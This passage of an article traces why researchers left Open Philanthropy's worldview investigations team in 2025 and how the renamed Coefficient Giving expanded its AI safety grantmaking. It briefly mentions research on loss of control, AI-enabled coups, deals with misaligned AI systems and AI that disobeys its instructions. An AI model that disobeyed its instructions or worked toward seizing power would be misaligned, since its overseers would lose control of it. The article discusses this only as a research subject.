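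She also blamed herself. She did not consider herself entrepreneurial, and found it hard to hire people for a programme whose purpose she had not fully worked out. She thought she might have finished the grants on AI agents faster on her own.

In September 2024 Cotra took four months off. She had considered leaving for good, and towards the end of the break she planned to work independently as a writer. She went back because Open Philanthropy was choosing a new director for its work on global catastrophic risks, and she thought the new director could use an adviser who didn't run a programme. Emily Oehlsen, also the organisation's president, became the director. Cotra spent most of 2025 helping her work out what earlier grants had achieved, what the organisation expected from AI, and how this should affect its strategy.

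This work was close to the original purpose of worldview investigations, except that Cotra was writing for one colleague, Oehlsen, instead of the public. Oehlsen needed the answers and was going to act on them, and Cotra liked the work better than her earlier research. She compared Karnofsky to the head of a university laboratory because he took a strong interest in her results but did not give her part of a larger project of his own. She said she had been lonely at Open Philanthropy for almost her entire time there, including the years when Karnofsky managed her.

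Even so, Cotra was soon looking at jobs elsewhere. She thought METR and Redwood Research would let her go deeper into a narrower subject, and she joined METR after a trial. METR's page *Ajeya Cotra* describes her work there as threat modelling and risk assessment for loss of control of advanced AI, which is much the same as her work in 2021.

### The departures of 2025

Davidson left for Forethought early in 2025. Forethought eventually published the report on AI-enabled coups, but Carlsmith wrote that much of the thinking behind it took place at Open Philanthropy. Finnveden moved to Redwood that summer. Some of his work appeared after the move, including work on making deals with misaligned AI systems and on whether developers should promise to be honest with them.

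Carlsmith was the last to leave, after almost seven years. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out Claude's intended character and behavior. His most specific reason was that he had been writing about the development of advanced AI "from a greater distance for many years". He was nearing the end of a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem, and wanted to see how his plan would look in practice and what it was missing.

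He was unsure that this was the right decision, and gave the serious counterargument that better instructions would not help much if most of the danger came from AI systems that disobey them. He thought the work was still worth trying, partly because an AI could also do great harm by following badly written instructions, and partly because his background suited it. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and included Anthropic among the companies that might cause this.

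Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about Carlsmith's choice to join Anthropic. One thought he had made the case for staying away and then joined anyway, and suggested he could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same arguments differently.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving within weeks of his last day. Berger attributed the new name to the growing number of donors the organisation advised. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. He did not link the name change to the end of the research team, and the timing was probably a coincidence.

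### Did the funder stop wanting the research?

Berger's letter gives some support to Cotra's view that the leaders lost interest after Karnofsky left. Berger had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and American policy. He was glad that his colleagues worked on AI, but at first doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they thought. Those doubts would probably have made him less interested than Karnofsky in long reports on timelines.

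The dates fit less well. Davidson stayed for about a year and a half after Karnofsky stopped running the organisation, and Carlsmith for more than two years. When Carlsmith left, he described Open Philanthropy as "so supportive of genuine inquiry" and thanked it for tolerating the time he spent on his own essays. A farewell post may leave out complaints, but he was frank about the faults of his new employer. Cotra left when she had a manager who wanted her research. The loss of Karnofsky therefore explains why 2023 and 2024 were hard for her, and perhaps why nobody rebuilt the team at once, but not most of the departures.

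Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that people often leave after a change of leadership because they took the job to work with a particular person. Cotra agreed that this was true of her, as Karnofsky was a large part of her reason for joining GiveWell in 2016.

### Did grantmaking take the researchers away?

The organisation increasingly needed grantmakers. Berger reported that giving to technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. He wrote that by early 2025 the field was held back mainly by a shortage of money and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful research directions. A leader with that view will want staff to find and fund people rather than spend a year on a report.

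Cari Tuna, one of the organisation's two main funders, has expressed similar impatience about another cause. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, she regretted that, after identifying lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019, the staff were slow to act, partly because they had decided to wait for more data and research. She concluded that "Uncertainty doesn't have to mean inaction".

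Of the four researchers who left in 2025, only Cotra is known to have moved into grantmaking before leaving. Davidson, Finnveden and Carlsmith left for jobs where they would continue thinking and writing about AI. The demand for grantmakers probably did more to keep Open Philanthropy from replacing its researchers than to draw them away.

### Better places to do the work

In his letter, Berger took the departures as a good sign, because people now had more places to study how to prepare for transformative AI. He gave Forethought and METR as examples, and added that Coefficient Giving could in some cases support this kind of work elsewhere.

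Cotra's own history supports his view. She joined GiveWell because in 2016 it offered the most intellectual depth on the question she cared about, how to choose the best charities. She thought that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have joined MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, and then looked for a job with a research group.

Open Philanthropy had helped to create these alternatives. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student project that became MATS. The first MATS group had five fellows, and the programme now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. Open Philanthropy later made large grants to organisations whose work was close to the team's own. In the autumn of 2026, Oehlsen reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that her staff had recommended over $70 million for Redwood across two years.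 They had also recommended $68 million for Epoch AI across three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

This explains where people went better than any other explanation does. Three of the four who left in 2025 chose research organisations with subjects very close to their own. It doesn't explain as well why they wanted to leave, since researchers who are happy where they are can ignore vacancies elsewhere. Carlsmith said he wanted direct contact with the companies building advanced AI, and Cotra said she wanted to concentrate on one problem instead of advising on all of them. Davidson's and Finnveden's reasons are less clear, though both continued research they had begun at Open Philanthropy.

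Pay may have had some influence. Berger wrote that people Coefficient Giving tried to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at a large AI company, and that he would not match this. None of those who left named money as a reason, and Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave Anthropic.

### Did political hostility make publishing too costly?

Cotra had found it harder to speak publicly from inside Open Philanthropy as AI became a political subject. According to Wiblin, the organisation's work on AI had begun to clash with large commercial interests and with people who disagreed with it about regulation, and some of them searched its publications for anything they could use to embarrass it.

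This is a plausible reason to move public research to an independent institute, but there is little evidence that it made anyone leave. Cotra said that the loss of openness bothered her much more when her daily work was also going badly, and that she had underrated ordinary matters such as who her manager was. She had also stayed when Open Philanthropy gave up some of its early ambitions for openness, well before 2023.

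Carlsmith's choice to join Anthropic also counts against this explanation. He agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there, although he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If his main complaint had been pressure on his writing, he would probably not have chosen an employer that had to approve some of it.

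### When AI systems supply the evidence

The team began with questions about AI that nobody could answer by experiment. By 2026, Berger could point to METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI models completed half the time, and to Epoch AI's index of capability, which combined the results of many tests. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had helped build one of the company's other products.

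These results changed his mind. He wrote that he had started each of the previous few years half expecting progress to slow, and that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He said he came to see rapid progress as the default after several years of rising measurements. He did not credit the team's reports, although some of his colleagues had been warning of short timelines for most of a decade.

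Shorter timelines also reduce the value of slow research. A two-year report takes up 7% of the time available if transformative AI is 30 years away, but half of it if transformative AI is four years away. This would have discouraged anyone from starting another report like Davidson's on takeoff speeds. But measurements don't remove the need for judgement. Berger noted that METR was struggling to continue its series because AI systems could now complete most of its tasks. Someone also still has to decide what a rising trend implies for a budget.

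### What Coefficient Giving has in late 2026

Berger and Oehlsen now state the organisation's views on timelines publicly. Berger wrote that the heads of the AI grantmaking teams were also paying closer attention to the possibility that transformative AI would arrive soon. Oehlsen wrote in the autumn that it might come within the next few years. Her timelines had shortened because of progress in AI capabilities, systems that write software with little supervision, AI companies' fast-growing revenue, and her daily use of the technology. She was uncertain, and thought most of the grants would be worthwhile even if timelines were long.

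She gave no probability and no date. A sceptical reader can't find the step they reject, whereas Kokotajlo did so when he changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. But most of her evidence is public, unlike the conversations behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate.

Grant commitments have grown much faster than the written case for them. Oehlsen reported that commitments for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. She expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone the staff committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. To move this fast, they shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. She said staff time was the main limit on further growth. In the spring, Coefficient Giving had advertised for more than ten grantmakers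 and senior generalists to work on catastrophic risks.

One group specialises in short timelines. Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* describes a team, led by Zabel, that looks for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI came soon, and gets them started. She previously ran the grants for training people to work on catastrophic risks. One of her senior staff, Max Daniel, once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zabel's team plans for the possibility that AI will arrive soon, which Carlsmith's team had investigated. The other AI teams choose grants that should do good under a range of timelines, and Berger wrote in March that the organisation had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

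Coefficient Giving has also paid other people to make forecasts. Open Philanthropy opened a forecasting grant programme in early 2024, separate from the worldview team. *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a 2025 Coefficient Giving recruitment page, lists forecasting among the division's teams. In the organisation's December 2025 newsletter, Klemin announced a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting. A 2026 job advertisement describing the division omits forecasting, but this is weak evidence that the programme has closed. Better forecasts of this kind could help staff estimate when AI might reach some level of ability, but not decide how much to spend as a result.

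Berger wanted his own researchers for that decision. He wrote that a good theoretical paper on using AI systems to do safety research was a long way from a plan for funding such work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for staff to close this gap (*Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*), at salaries of $319,500 to $416,000. One question for them was where to set the funding bar, given likely investment returns and the money other donors might bring. Cotra had worked on a version of this question in 2021, when she tried to estimate what the last long-termist dollar could buy.
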